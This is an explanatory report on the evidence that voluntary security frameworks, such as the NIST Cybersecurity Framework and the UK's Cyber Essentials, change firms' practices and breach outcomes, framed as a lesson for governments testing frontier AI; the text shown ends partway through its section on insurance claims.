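# Do voluntary cybersecurity frameworks change what firms do? The evidence, and its lessons for testing frontier AI

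## Voluntary security frameworks and how their effects can be measured

A voluntary security framework is a published set of security practices that no law requires firms to follow. These practices, called security controls, are mostly familiar ones, such as two-step login, prompt software updates, backups and a list of the machines the firm owns. Governments publish or endorse these frameworks hoping that firms will better protect themselves, their customers and their suppliers. The basic question is whether firms do what a government asks when it cannot compel them. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, because governments test the hacking ability of the most capable AI models largely by agreement with the developers.

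Most published figures on voluntary security frameworks can be accurate even if the framework changed nothing. For example, a ministry reports how many firms have signed up, or an insurer reports that members claim less often than other customers.

### From guidance to law

Schemes differ in how much pressure they put on a firm. The usual order, from least to most, runs as follows.

| Scheme | What the firm does | Who checks | What the firm risks |
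|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Reads published advice and uses what it likes | Nobody | Nothing |
| Public pledge | Announces that it will meet stated goals | Journalists, customers and rivals, if they look | Embarrassment |
| Self-attestation | Declares that it meets a requirement | Nobody outside the firm | Trouble later, if the declaration proves false |
| Certificate | Applies for a document showing that it meets a standard | Usually an assessor outside the firm | Losing the certificate |
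| Condition of a contract | Meets the standard in order to win or keep business | The customer, insurer or platform | Losing the business |
| Law | Meets the standard because it must | A regulator or court | Fines or an order to stop |

One standard can fit several of these rows at once. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, is guidance for a firm that only reads it and a certificate for a firm that hires an auditor. It is close to compulsory for a supplier whose largest customer insists on the certificate. Such a customer is a gatekeeper, meaning a business that makes someone else's voluntary standard a condition of trade. Firms therefore differ widely in how free they are to refuse a standard, even when it is called voluntary.

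A firm's reason for joining also matters. *Making Sense of Certification Internalization* (Danylak, Lins and colleagues, 2022) sorts the motives in earlier research into three groups. Some firms want to improve, some give way to pressure from governments or customers, and some want to advertise a quality that buyers cannot see. Only the first motive requires a firm to change its daily practice.

### Four levels of evidence

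Suppose a framework recommends two-step login. Adoption means that a firm says it uses the framework. Practice change means that the firm then switches on two-step login and would not have done so without the framework. An outcome would be fewer break-ins at that firm. A population-wide effect would be fewer break-ins across all firms, including those that never adopted the framework, and this is usually what a government wants.

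Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. If one firm in a hundred holds a certificate that halves its holders' breach rate, the national rate falls by about half of one per cent. The national effect could be smaller if attackers move on to unprotected firms, or larger if certified firms make their suppliers improve.

Adoption is the easiest level to measure. Researchers can send out a survey, consult a register or read company websites. In *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026) read the websites of 97 Finnish technology firms and counted 35 with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. A count like this cannot show whether the certificate covers the whole firm or one department, or what the staff do differently.

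Measuring what a firm does in practice requires someone to inspect its systems. An auditor can see them from the inside, but on a date for which the firm has prepared. Outside scans avoid that problem. They probe internet-facing machines for open ports, misconfigurations and malicious traffic, and can cover thousands of firms without needing permission. But *Construction and Analysis of a Large-Scale Firm-Level Cybersecurity Posture Dataset* (Hajizada, Adams and Moore, 2024) notes that scans do not observe controls directly. A scan can detect an outdated web server but miss that nobody has ever tested the backups. Insurers have better information because they question applicants in detail about their controls, but they seldom share the answers, and the answers may not match what applicants do.

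Hajizada and colleagues used a commercial database of the software that companies have installed, and sorted the security products into the five functions of the framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2022 nearly 98% of firms had a product serving at least one function, but only 2.4% had products serving all five. Earlier interviews with chief security officers had suggested that most firms follow a framework of this kind when they decide what to buy. Part of the apparent gap between the interviews and the 2.4% figure comes from how the study measured adoption. Only eight products in the database served the function that almost every firm lacked, identifying its own equipment, and a firm that keeps its inventory in a spreadsheet would count as having none. The figure is weak evidence about how secure firms are, but it illustrates how much a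 firm's reported use of a framework can differ from what an outsider can observe.

None of these sources shows on its own that a framework changed what a firm does. An audit may find two-step login in place, but the firm could have installed it because of an insurer, or three years before joining the framework. To isolate the framework's effect, researchers need measurements from before the firm joined and a comparison with similar firms that did not join.

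Outcome data have a different problem, since breaches are recorded only when somebody notices and reports them. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's annual *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* includes only attacks that organisations identified and were willing to disclose, and the department warns that it may understate the total. Uneven counting is a bigger problem than undercounting when judging a framework. A firm that adopts a framework and installs monitoring software will find intrusions it used to miss, so its recorded breaches may rise as its security improves. Hajizada and colleagues note that company filings with the US securities regulator also tend to leave incidents out. Insurance claims are more reliable because money changes hands, but they cover only firms that bought insurance and losses large enough to claim for.

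Measuring a framework's effect across a whole population of firms requires data on all of them over several years, and the threat changes during that time. If breaches rise by 10% while a framework spreads, they might have risen by 20% without it.

### Why members look better, or worse, than other firms

The most common error in this field is to compare firms that joined a scheme with firms that did not and credit the scheme with the difference. An invented example shows how large the error can be. Careful firms have a 5% chance of making an insurance claim in any year, and careless firms have a 20% chance. A certificate has no effect on security, but careful firms are more likely to apply for it, so 80% of holders are careful, compared with 30% of other firms. The yearly claim rate is therefore 8% among holders and 15.5% among other firms, a difference due entirely to the mix of careful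 and careless firms in each group.

Holders then claim at a rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%, and other firms at 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%. The holders' claim rate is 48% lower even though the certificate had no effect.

This is a selection effect, meaning that joiners already differed from non-joiners before they joined. An insurer can still use the 48% figure to charge certified firms less, because they are safer customers. But the figure doesn't help a government that wants fewer breaches, because careless firms would still claim at 20% if it persuaded them all to get certified. If a tenth of firms hold the certificate, the national claim rate is 14.75%, the same as if the certificate had never existed. The British government quotes a comparison of this kind for its Cyber Essentials certificate, based on insurance claims by holders.

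Adjusting for size and industry helps only partly, because the trait that matters is how careful a firm is, and no database records that. A better method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in members' results after joining with the change among non-members over the same years. This removes the effect of any fixed gap between careful and careless firms. It still fails when firms join just as they were about to improve anyway, for instance after hiring a new head of security.

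Voluntary certification can also attract worse firms. TRUSTe was a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, and Edelman argued in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009) that lax checking had made its seal attractive to untrustworthy sites. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reported that 5.4% of sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites on a list of more than 500,000 popular ones. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, and Edelman sat on its advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or pages first. Both sides could be right, because a site can improve its practices to qualify for the seal and still be less trustworthy than average.

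### Joining without changing

A firm can also join a scheme for appearance without changing its daily practice. This is called symbolic adoption, and Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, compare it to a house with an alarm sticker in the window and no alarm. Symbolic adoption need not involve lying. Danylak and colleagues describe certified firms that barely pass the audit and never make the standard part of their staff's work. Two of the companies they interviewed would look alike on a register of certificates, though they responded differently to similar criteria. One lacked a tool for keeping a required record of how it processed personal data, and its team decided that knowing where to find the information was enough. The other compared the criteria with its own habits and went on to automate its checks on which employees could open which systems.

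That likeness makes symbolic adoption so hard to study. Angst and colleagues had records from more than 5,000 American hospitals but could not observe which ones had adopted security practices in name only. They inferred two groups from how breaches changed over time, then used traits such as size, age and ownership to argue that one group's adoption was symbolic. Breaches rose faster in that group, but the model had used the breaches to form the groups. Their work shows that hospitals with similar security tools can fare very differently, but it is much weaker evidence that symbolic adoption is the reason.

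Firms have an economic motive to get a security label and go no further, because they pay the full cost of security but bear only part of the loss when it fails. The Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), called the result "rational underinvestment". For example, the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped the company's British factories for five weeks, affected about 5,000 businesses and cost the country an estimated £1.9 billion, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The carmaker bore somewhat more than half of that cost, and suppliers and other businesses that depended on it bore the rest, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*.

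Suppose, again with invented figures, that a protective measure costs £70,000 a year and prevents £100,000 of expected losses, of which £55,000 would fall on the firm. The country would gain £30,000 but the firm would lose £15,000, so a well-run firm would not buy the measure. Publishing a framework does not change these amounts. It can help a security manager choose among products whose quality is hard to judge, but, as Hajizada and colleagues observe, it does not help set the budget. A gatekeeper adds the value of a contract to what the firm gains from the measure.

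### The precedent from the chemical industry

Researchers measured voluntary programmes against hard outcome data long before anyone did so for cybersecurity. The best-known case is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster had ruined the industry's reputation. The association made the programme a condition of membership, but members assessed themselves each year, with the chief executive signing the assessment, and none was ever expelled for falling short. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using emissions reports that federal law required from members and non-members alike. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Members polluted more than their peers when the programme began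 and showed no sign of improving faster afterwards. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, but that result lost statistical significance once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so the study is better evidence of no detectable benefit than of harm. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same decade, so anyone who studied only members could have mistaken this wider decline for an effect of Responsible Care.

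King and Lenox suspected that the programme needed sanctions, applied by outsiders who knew what the firms were doing. From 2005, the programme met part of this need by requiring third-party verification, a check by an assessor from outside the firm. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), which covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, reports no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either, though accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement would be easy to miss. One likely reason for these results is that an auditor could confirm that a plant had a pollution-prevention programme even if its emissions had not changed. According to King and Lenox, the original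 codes required firms to run such a programme but let them decide how much to reduce pollution.

Self-regulation in the American nuclear industry had stronger enforcement. The industry's association inspected the plants itself, and King and Lenox recount that it twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

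## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework in American critical infrastructure

The United States turned to a voluntary cybersecurity framework for power, water, banking and other essential services after several cybersecurity bills failed in Congress in 2011 and 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. President Obama instead issued an executive order in February 2013 that gave agencies no new regulatory power. It directed NIST, an agency with no regulatory role, to lead the writing of the framework within a year.

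The order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), also required the framework to include guidance on measuring how well an organisation was carrying it out. Each year, the agencies responsible for particular industries had to report to the president on how far the owners of the most critical systems were taking part. The order also called for incentives to join.

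NIST published the first version of the framework on 12 February 2014, after consulting hundreds of organisations. It sorted security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. That December, Congress wrote NIST's role into law and directed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies on its behalf, to review the framework regularly.

Version 1.1, released in April 2018, kept the five functions but added a category on risks from suppliers and a section on self-assessment. The number of subcategories, the framework's most specific goals, rose from almost 100 to 108, by the count in GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022). Version 2.0, published as NIST (2024), made larger changes. NIST added a sixth function, govern, which covers strategy, responsibilities, oversight and suppliers. It also dropped "critical infrastructure"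 from the title, addressed organisations of every size and industry, and put examples and short guides for beginners online. No version has set a minimum level of security.

### How a firm uses the framework

The framework lists goals under each function, divided into categories and then subcategories. The identify function, for example, includes asset management, which means knowing what equipment, software and data the organisation has. NIST calls these goals "outcomes", although most describe security practices rather than results such as fewer breaches.

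A firm first decides which of its systems to cover and gathers its existing policies and records. It then writes a current profile, describing how far it meets each goal, and a target profile, describing where it wants to be. It compares the two, draws up a plan to close the gaps, carries it out and updates the profile.

The firm can also place itself in one of four tiers, which describe how methodically it manages risk. A firm in Tier 1 ("partial") deals with problems informally as they arise, while a firm in Tier 4 ("adaptive") continuously improves its practices. Tier 2 is called "risk informed" and Tier 3 "repeatable". NIST encourages a firm to move up when its risks or legal duties are greater, or when the benefits justify the cost.

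A hypothetical water utility serves 20,000 people and controls its pumps and chlorine dosing by computer. Outside contractors log in remotely to fix faults. The manager limits the profile to the treatment plant and starts with four categories.

| Category | Current profile | Target profile | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset management (identify) | A list of office computers only | A list that includes every pump controller | Survey the plant in spring |
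| Access control (protect) | Contractors share one password | Separate accounts with two-step login | Replace the password this month |
| Continuous monitoring (detect) | Nobody reads the login records | Staff review them weekly | Wait for next year's budget |
| Recovery plan (recover) | Staff could run the plant by hand but have never practised | A drill every year | Hold the first drill in autumn |

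The manager deals with the shared password first, because an intruder who had it could change the chlorine dose. Monitoring has to wait because the utility cannot afford it yet. The utility rates itself Tier 1 and aims for Tier 2.

The exercise could be useful, since the manager may not have realised the pump controllers were missing from the list. But the utility chooses every entry in the table. If the manager had copied the current profile into the target column, there would be no gaps to close, and the utility could still truthfully say it used the framework.

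### Why the framework resists audit

NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe outcomes nor how they may be achieved", and that its goals are not a checklist. An auditor can check whether a firm has written an accurate profile, but cannot fail the firm for weak security because the framework sets no minimum level of security. The chemical industry's original Responsible Care codes had a similar weakness.

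A firm whose security is already good can also adopt the framework honestly and change nothing. The White House's *Cybersecurity — Executive Order 13636* acknowledged when the order came out that some companies already had strong controls.

Some security specialists doubted from the start that firms would act without more pressure. Lemos (2014), in *NIST Cyber-Security Framework Means Little Without Adoption*, quoted Dave Frymier, chief information security officer of the technology company Unisys, as saying that the framework lacked incentives and would probably not spread widely without legislation. He reasoned that a company that spends more on security than its rivals puts itself at a cost disadvantage, whereas a legal minimum would raise everyone's costs by roughly the same amount.

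### Can it serve as a legal standard of care?

The lack of a minimum also matters when customers sue a company after a breach. The court may have to decide whether the company met the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable firm. A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defence against data-breach suits if they follow a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

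Choi (2024), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, argues that a firm's conformity with the framework reveals little about whether the firm was careful. A conventional standard makes practice uniform, but NIST's frameworks for software and security allow a wide range of practices.

Choi traces this looseness to NIST's earlier failure with stricter rules. In the 1970s and 1980s, the agency issued standards for the federal government's own software. Its standard for the programming language COBOL worked well at first, and by 1977 more than 61% of the government's domestic computer installations used the language. But NIST took years to approve standards for other languages, and programmers moved to newer ones without waiting. Developers also largely ignored its detailed instructions on documenting and testing software. Choi argues that NIST's encryption standards lasted because the task was narrow.

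Choi concludes from this history that there may be no single standard of reasonable care for software, and that a central agency is unlikely to provide a shortcut to one. On this view, lawmakers who write the framework into a liability law are letting firms govern themselves while appearing to impose a standard.

Other legal scholars cited in Choi's notes are more favourable. William McGeveran sees the overlap between the framework and independent industry standards as evidence that experts agree on the core of a firm's duty. Scott Shackelford and colleagues found that state laws seemed to be converging on a combination of NIST's framework and one other list of controls. They also called NIST's framework the dominant one among small and medium-sized businesses. The framework might have attracted fewer users if it had been stricter.

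The framework also gives engineers and directors a common vocabulary. Jeff Greene, a policy lawyer at the security company Symantec, told Lemos that it had helped the company's specialists talk to non-technical people. A council of financial firms has mapped the framework to the rules its members already face. A 2017 executive order made the framework compulsory for federal agencies. An insurer assessing an applicant, or a court hearing a claim, can use the framework to ask what a firm did about each kind of risk.

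These benefits do not answer Choi's objection, because a shared list of questions helps a judge find out what a firm did, but not how much it should have done. Charlotte Tschider, whom Choi also cites, observes that flexible standards leave courts with "great difficulty" in deciding whether a firm's practices were reasonable.

Government agencies that wanted firmer standards than the framework have had to add their own. In October 2022 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, published a list of baseline measures that correspond to practices in the framework, though these too are voluntary. The number of binding rules has also grown. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations for private organisations, spread across nine sectors. A firm's security work may therefore result more from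 one of these rules than from the framework.

### How many firms say they use it

An early estimate of adoption comes from a February 2016 survey of 338 American IT and security professionals, which Dimensional Research ran for Tenable, a cybersecurity company. Friedman reported that 43% of respondents said that within the next year they would have adopted the framework or planned to adopt it. That figure combines existing users with firms that only planned to adopt it.

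Tenable's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework Adoption on the Rise* gives lower figures for actual use, at 37% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees and 17% of those with 100 to 1,000. Tenable's *Survey Report* adds that 84% of the organisations surveyed used some kind of security framework. All of these figures are probably too high for American business as a whole, because a firm with no security or IT staff would have had nobody to answer the questions.

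Later figures come mainly from federal agencies, which asked different questions of different industries.

| Sponsor and date | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable, 2016 | 338 IT and security professionals | Had adopted, or planned to, within a year | 43% |
| CISA, 2019 | 100 small and medium-sized firms in information technology | Used it, alone or with other frameworks | 63% |
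| Department of Energy, by 2021 | Respondents to a poll sent to 145 experts at 77 energy companies | Said they had implemented it | 71% |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2021 | 264 water utilities eligible for free assessments | The agency judged that they had adopted it | 55% |
| Department of Health and Human Services, 2023 | Hospitals that answered an outside survey | Share of the framework that they had adopted | 70.7% |

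The table does not show a trend, because the questions and the groups surveyed differ. The hospital figure, for instance, means that the hospitals that replied had adopted 70.7% of the framework's contents, not that 70.7% of hospitals used it. CISA's respondents also identified themselves with seven other sectors, each of which contains thousands of businesses but had no more than 40 respondents.

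The Department of Transportation received more replies, 857 in all, when it surveyed its sector in 2021. Agriculture officials sent questions to about 350 representatives of food and farming organisations but received too few answers to use. The agencies also had download counts, including 1.6 million for the framework itself by October 2021, but these don't show whether anyone used what they downloaded.

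These percentages suggest that many large organisations, and many of those that answer government surveys, say they use the framework. None of the percentages covers the whole economy, and the newest dates from 2023, so they do not provide a reliable national rate.

### What the federal auditors found

Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and gives nine agencies the lead role in protecting them. The Treasury, for example, leads on financial services. In February 2018, four years after the framework appeared, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* reported that none of the nine had measured the framework's use in their sectors. It recommended that all nine develop a way to do so.

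Two years later, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that two of the nine agencies had developed methods to measure adoption and two more had started. None had collected evidence of sector-wide improvement. GAO's 2022 review counted sectors instead of agencies, and found that the lead agencies had determined adoption among at least some organisations in three of the 16 sectors, had begun work in four, and had done nothing to measure it in nine. They had identified improvements in only two sectors.

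Even the three successes provide little evidence about voluntary adoption. For the government's own facilities, a presidential order had made the framework compulsory. In defence, officials checked whether contracts required a related set of controls, NIST SP 800-171. About 95% did, but that does not show that suppliers complied. Only the water sector involved organisations that were free to ignore the framework.

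Making a framework compulsory also does not guarantee that organisations will follow it. In May 2018, a year after the presidential order, officials rated 71 of 96 federal agencies at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework.

Eight of the nine lead agencies told the auditors that so little information existed because the framework was voluntary. Firms did not have to report anything, and the Treasury said it had no authority to make financial institutions answer. Five agencies said they could not isolate the framework's effect. Energy officials said that if a firm installed a security tool in line with the framework and the tool then blocked an attack, the firm would not know whether to credit the framework or the tool.

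By mid-2026, seven of the nine agencies had satisfied GAO's 2020 recommendation to collect and report improvements, while Energy and the Treasury had not. But GAO closed the recommendation to one of the seven, the Department of Agriculture, after the department determined that the extent of improvement was unknown because organisations had little information and were unwilling to share it.

The same problem arose when GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) examined defences against ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. In the four sectors GAO selected, no lead agency knew how widely firms had adopted NIST's recommended practices. The Department of Transportation objected to collecting the figures, arguing that it could not verify voluntary answers or assume they were complete, and that they would capture only one moment. GAO replied that even a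 limited snapshot would provide a baseline. The department is right that such answers are weak evidence, but without a baseline it cannot tell whether practice is improving.

### Evidence on practice and breaches

Some users do report changes. All 12 organisations that GAO interviewed for its 2020 review used the framework at least in part, and they described benefits such as better identification of risks. But GAO selected the 12, so they do not represent firms in general. In the energy poll, only 12 of the 57 respondents who answered questions about using the framework reported improvements in basic security practices, 11 in risk management and seven in incident response.

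The most detailed before-and-after figures come from the water sector. The Environmental Protection Agency offered utilities a free assessment, help with an action plan and two follow-up assessments. The 146 utilities that completed all three assessments reported carrying out 38% of the framework's activities at first and 50% by the end. GAO describes this gain of 12 percentage points as an increase of about 32%, which is correct relative to the starting level, but half of the activities were still missing.

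Some of that gain probably reflects real changes in practice, since the utilities received a plan and knew an assessor would return. But those that volunteered and stayed to the end may have been keener to improve than other utilities, and the programme had no comparison group. It also tested the framework together with free expert help. Most firms that download the framework receive no such help, so the result is a poor guide to what publishing the framework achieves on its own.

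The Department of Defense reported a larger gain, averaging 42% in the relevant practices, among contractors that went through its security analysis more than once. That figure excludes contractors that went through it only once.

Evidence that the framework reduces breaches is weaker still. The nearest measure comes from the Department of Homeland Security, which offers to scan organisations' networks for weaknesses. On the networks it scanned, the average number of flaws that attackers were known to exploit fell between April 2022 and June 2023. GAO accepted this as evidence of improvement linked to the framework. But the scans alert organisations to flaws, which could explain the fall whether or not those organisations used the framework. Fewer flaws also need not mean fewer breaches, and the department did not report whether breaches fell.

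Federal breach records cannot fill the gap. The FBI counted 870 critical infrastructure organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2022, a figure that GAO considers incomplete because reporting is mostly voluntary. Researchers would also need to know which of those organisations used the framework. A certification scheme produces a list of certificate holders that an insurer can match against its claims, but NIST does not certify users of its framework, so no such list exists.

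## Cyber Essentials in the United Kingdom

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in June 2014, four months after NIST published its framework. Unlike the NIST framework, Cyber Essentials sets a fixed minimum, and organisations that meet it receive a certificate.

Cyber Essentials belongs to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity. The scheme aims to stop common internet attacks that people carry out with widely available tools. The NCSC compares these attackers to a thief who tries a front door to see if it is unlocked. Organisations that expect skilled attackers to target them specifically need further protection.

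### Five controls and two certificates

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, sets out the five groups of controls.

| Control | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| Firewalls | Block internet connections that it does not need |
| Secure configuration | Set up its computers to run only the services they need |
| User access control | Give accounts only to authorised people, with no more access than their work requires |
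| Malware protection | Stop known malicious software and untrusted programs from running |
| Security update management | Install fixes for known flaws, within 14 days of their release |

For the basic certificate, an applicant completes an online questionnaire and someone at board level signs it. An assessor from one of more than 340 licensed companies then reviews the answers and any supporting documents, but does not test the applicant's systems. Cyber Essentials Plus requires the same five controls, but an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's equipment. Holders must renew every year.

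The basic certificate therefore falls between self-attestation and third-party verification, because an outsider reads the answers but relies on the applicant to describe its systems accurately. *Mind the Security Gap* (2023), a thesis on how well the scheme suits large organisations, concludes that a customer could not rely on either the basic or the Plus certificate as independent assurance. Its research included a survey of large organisations, an interview with a former assessor and a review of every question about the controls and every Plus test. The thesis also notes that some organisations held a certificate when they suffered high-profile attacks. Those attacks alone do not prove that the scheme fails, since no set of basic controls stops every attack.

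The government attached two incentives to the certificate. British organisations with a turnover below £20 million can get £25,000 of cyber insurance at no extra charge if their certificate covers the whole organisation. Since October 2014, suppliers have needed a certificate for central government contracts that involve personal information or certain technical products and services.

Passing can cost much more than the assessment fee, because many applicants have to replace equipment or change how they work. An earlier survey put the average total at £1,894 for organisations with fewer than 10 staff and £31,459 for those with 250 or more.

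### Who has joined

Assessors issued about 500 certificates a month in January 2017 and more than 3,500 a month by February 2024. By then 31,294 organisations held a certificate, and 9,905 of them also held Cyber Essentials Plus. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* noted that more than 5 million organisations were eligible, so fewer than 1% of them held a certificate almost ten years after the scheme began.

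Certification has continued to grow. Assessors issued about 38,600 basic certificates and 12,500 Plus certificates in the year to June 2025. In the year to June 2026 they issued 46,245 and 15,185, according to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), which uses government data. CyberSmart sells certification. The basic and Plus totals overlap because every Plus holder must also have a basic certificate.

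The 1% figure understates how common certification is among larger businesses, because most of Britain's 5.5 million businesses have no employees. CyberSmart instead compared the number of certificates issued each year with the number of businesses that have employees.

| Size of business | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (250 or more staff) | 40.4% | 45.6% | 51.6% |
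| Medium (50 to 249) | 17.6% | 20.2% | 23.8% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 5.2% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Micro (under 10) | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

These shares are somewhat too high, because one organisation can hold several certificates, and charities and public bodies hold some of them. Even so, certification has become common among large employers but remains rare among the smallest, which are the least likely to have their own security staff. The latest share across all businesses with employees is 3.3%.

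Most organisations that join stay for at least another year. In the second quarter of 2026, renewals equalled 85% of the certificates issued in the same quarter a year earlier, at the bottom of the usual 85% to 90% range.

When Pye Tait surveyed organisations without a Cyber Essentials certificate in late 2023, only 26% recognised the scheme's name, ranging from 20% of micro organisations to 46% of large ones. Computer Weekly reported that in a government survey, the share of businesses that said they follow the scheme rose from 23% to 30% within a year, and the share of charities rose from 19% to 28%.

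In the government's 2023 breaches survey, 20% of businesses said they had controls in all of the scheme's five areas, far more than had a certificate. Some may have adopted the controls without paying for an assessment, while others may have overrated themselves. Pye Tait's survey suggests that even formal security programmes leave gaps, though the group was small. Of 53 organisations that had the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls.

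### What the 2024 evaluation measured

The government hired Pye Tait in 2023 to assess whether the scheme had made the British economy more resilient to cyberattacks. The evaluators considered measuring organisations before and after they joined, but that would have meant waiting at least a year. They chose instead to run a single survey of organisations with and without certificates.

They also decided not to estimate the effect on successful attacks, because attacks may be rare at any one organisation and victims may not disclose them. Instead, they used the survey to ask what organisations believed, knew and did.

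The first group consisted of 606 organisations, of which 532 held a certificate and 74 had let theirs lapse. Certification companies forwarded an online questionnaire to their customers, so the response rate is unknown. Pye Tait gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points for current holders, but that assumes a random sample. The sample was not random, and organisations that liked the scheme may have been more willing to answer.

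The comparison group was 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Interviewers surveyed 491 of them by telephone, after contacting 8,845 organisations, a response rate of 6%. The evaluators weighted the answers so the two groups had a similar mix of sizes and locations. They did not match organisations on other traits, such as how good their security had been before they joined.

Holders and former holders gave the scheme high marks:

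| Answer from current and former holders | Share |
|---|---|
| It improved their understanding of the steps that reduce risk | 88% |
| It improved their understanding of the risks | 85% |
| They were confident that the controls had improved their protection | 82% |
| They had taken security measures beyond the five controls | 76% |
| It made the whole organisation take security more seriously | 71% |

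Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they look. The 85% includes 20% who said the scheme had helped only "to a limited extent". The question behind the 76% did not cover whether the certificate was the reason for the extra measures.

Survey respondents also rated how fully they would have put each control in place if they had never sought a certificate, from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("the full extent"). The average was 9.2 for firewalls, 9.1 for malware protection and 8.4 for each of the other three controls. Taken literally, these answers mean that the certificate changed little about what most organisations did. Pye Tait suggests that joiners may already have been unusually careful, or may have overestimated what they would have done on their own. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

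The comparison group did not settle the matter either. Among current and former holders, 97% were confident that they consistently took steps to assess and reduce security risks, compared with 94% of organisations that had never held a certificate. The second group was more likely to be "very confident", at 58% against 49%. Pye Tait attributes this to probable overconfidence among organisations that nobody had assessed. That may well be right, but the evaluation also counts holders' confidence as evidence that the scheme works, which is weak evidence if confidence is a poor guide to security.

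Better evidence that practices changed comes from 33 follow-up interviews, in which about half of the organisations said certification had exposed weaknesses. One large company found 500 to 600 machines near the end of their working lives that nobody would otherwise have been watching. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, already met about 90% of the requirements when it applied for the basic certificate. When it later moved up to Plus, the outside assessor found further faults, which the company fixed. Two other organisations called the basic questionnaire a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts. These accounts show that the scheme changes practice in some organisations, but they don't show how often this happens.

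Counts of attacks would not have settled the question. In an earlier survey, 50% of certificate holders said attackers had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never been certified. Holders may notice more attacks, or organisations that attract attackers may be more likely to get certified.

Pye Tait nevertheless concludes that the scheme "is providing cyber security protection to organisations of all sizes". It bases this conclusion on the survey answers, insurance data and laboratory-style tests of the controls.

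### How many attacks the controls could stop

The tests come from a government-funded Lancaster University study of small firms. For *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*, Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015) picked 200 flaws at random from a public catalogue of software and hardware vulnerabilities, half from 2013 and half from 2014. If an attacker could not use widely available tools to exploit a flaw remotely, they replaced it with another. They then interviewed four small firms, in finance, specialist scientific services, web development and hospitality, and modelled each firm's network.

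The researchers worked out on paper which flaws applied to each network and judged whether the five controls would protect it, without trying to break in. The report found that the controls mitigated more than 99% of the vulnerabilities in the four firms, and that none were mitigated without the controls.

That figure combines full and partial protection. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) later reported the two separately for the 137 flaws that applied to at least one firm.

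| Effect of the controls | All 200 flaws | The 137 that applied to at least one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection | 131 (65.5%) | 95 (69.3%) |
| Partial protection | 61 (30.5%) | 40 (29.2%) |
| No protection | 8 (4%) | 2 (1.5%) |

In nearly all the partial cases, the firm had to wait for the manufacturer to release a fix. Until then, an attacker could still use the flaw even if the firm followed the scheme carefully. It is more accurate to say that the controls fully dealt with about two-thirds of the flaws and would deal with most of the rest once a fix was available.

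Even the lower figure depends on a firm applying the controls almost perfectly. Such and colleagues questioned whether certified firms do so, and noted evidence that people often delay software updates. A specialist quoted in ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* said many certificate holders still handle updates reactively or informally.

The tests also excluded phishing, dishonest employees and attacks aimed at a particular victim. Worldwide, 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, according to Verizon figures in CyberSmart's *2026 Mid-Year Cyber Review* (2026). The controls may help against other kinds of attack, since limiting user access reduces what an intruder can do with a stolen password, but the Lancaster researchers did not measure that. They also gave every flaw equal weight, although criminals use some far more than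 others.

In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 45 real breaches and identified the points at which controls could have protected the victims. Real breaches are a better starting point than a random list of flaws. But like the Lancaster tests, the study shows what the controls can do when they are in place, not whether certified organisations suffer fewer breaches.

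### The insurance claims

The government's main evidence on outcomes comes from insurance claims. The NCSC's 2023 annual review, using data for 2022, reported that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy but no certificate. A year later IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the NCSC, reported a figure of 92% in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024).

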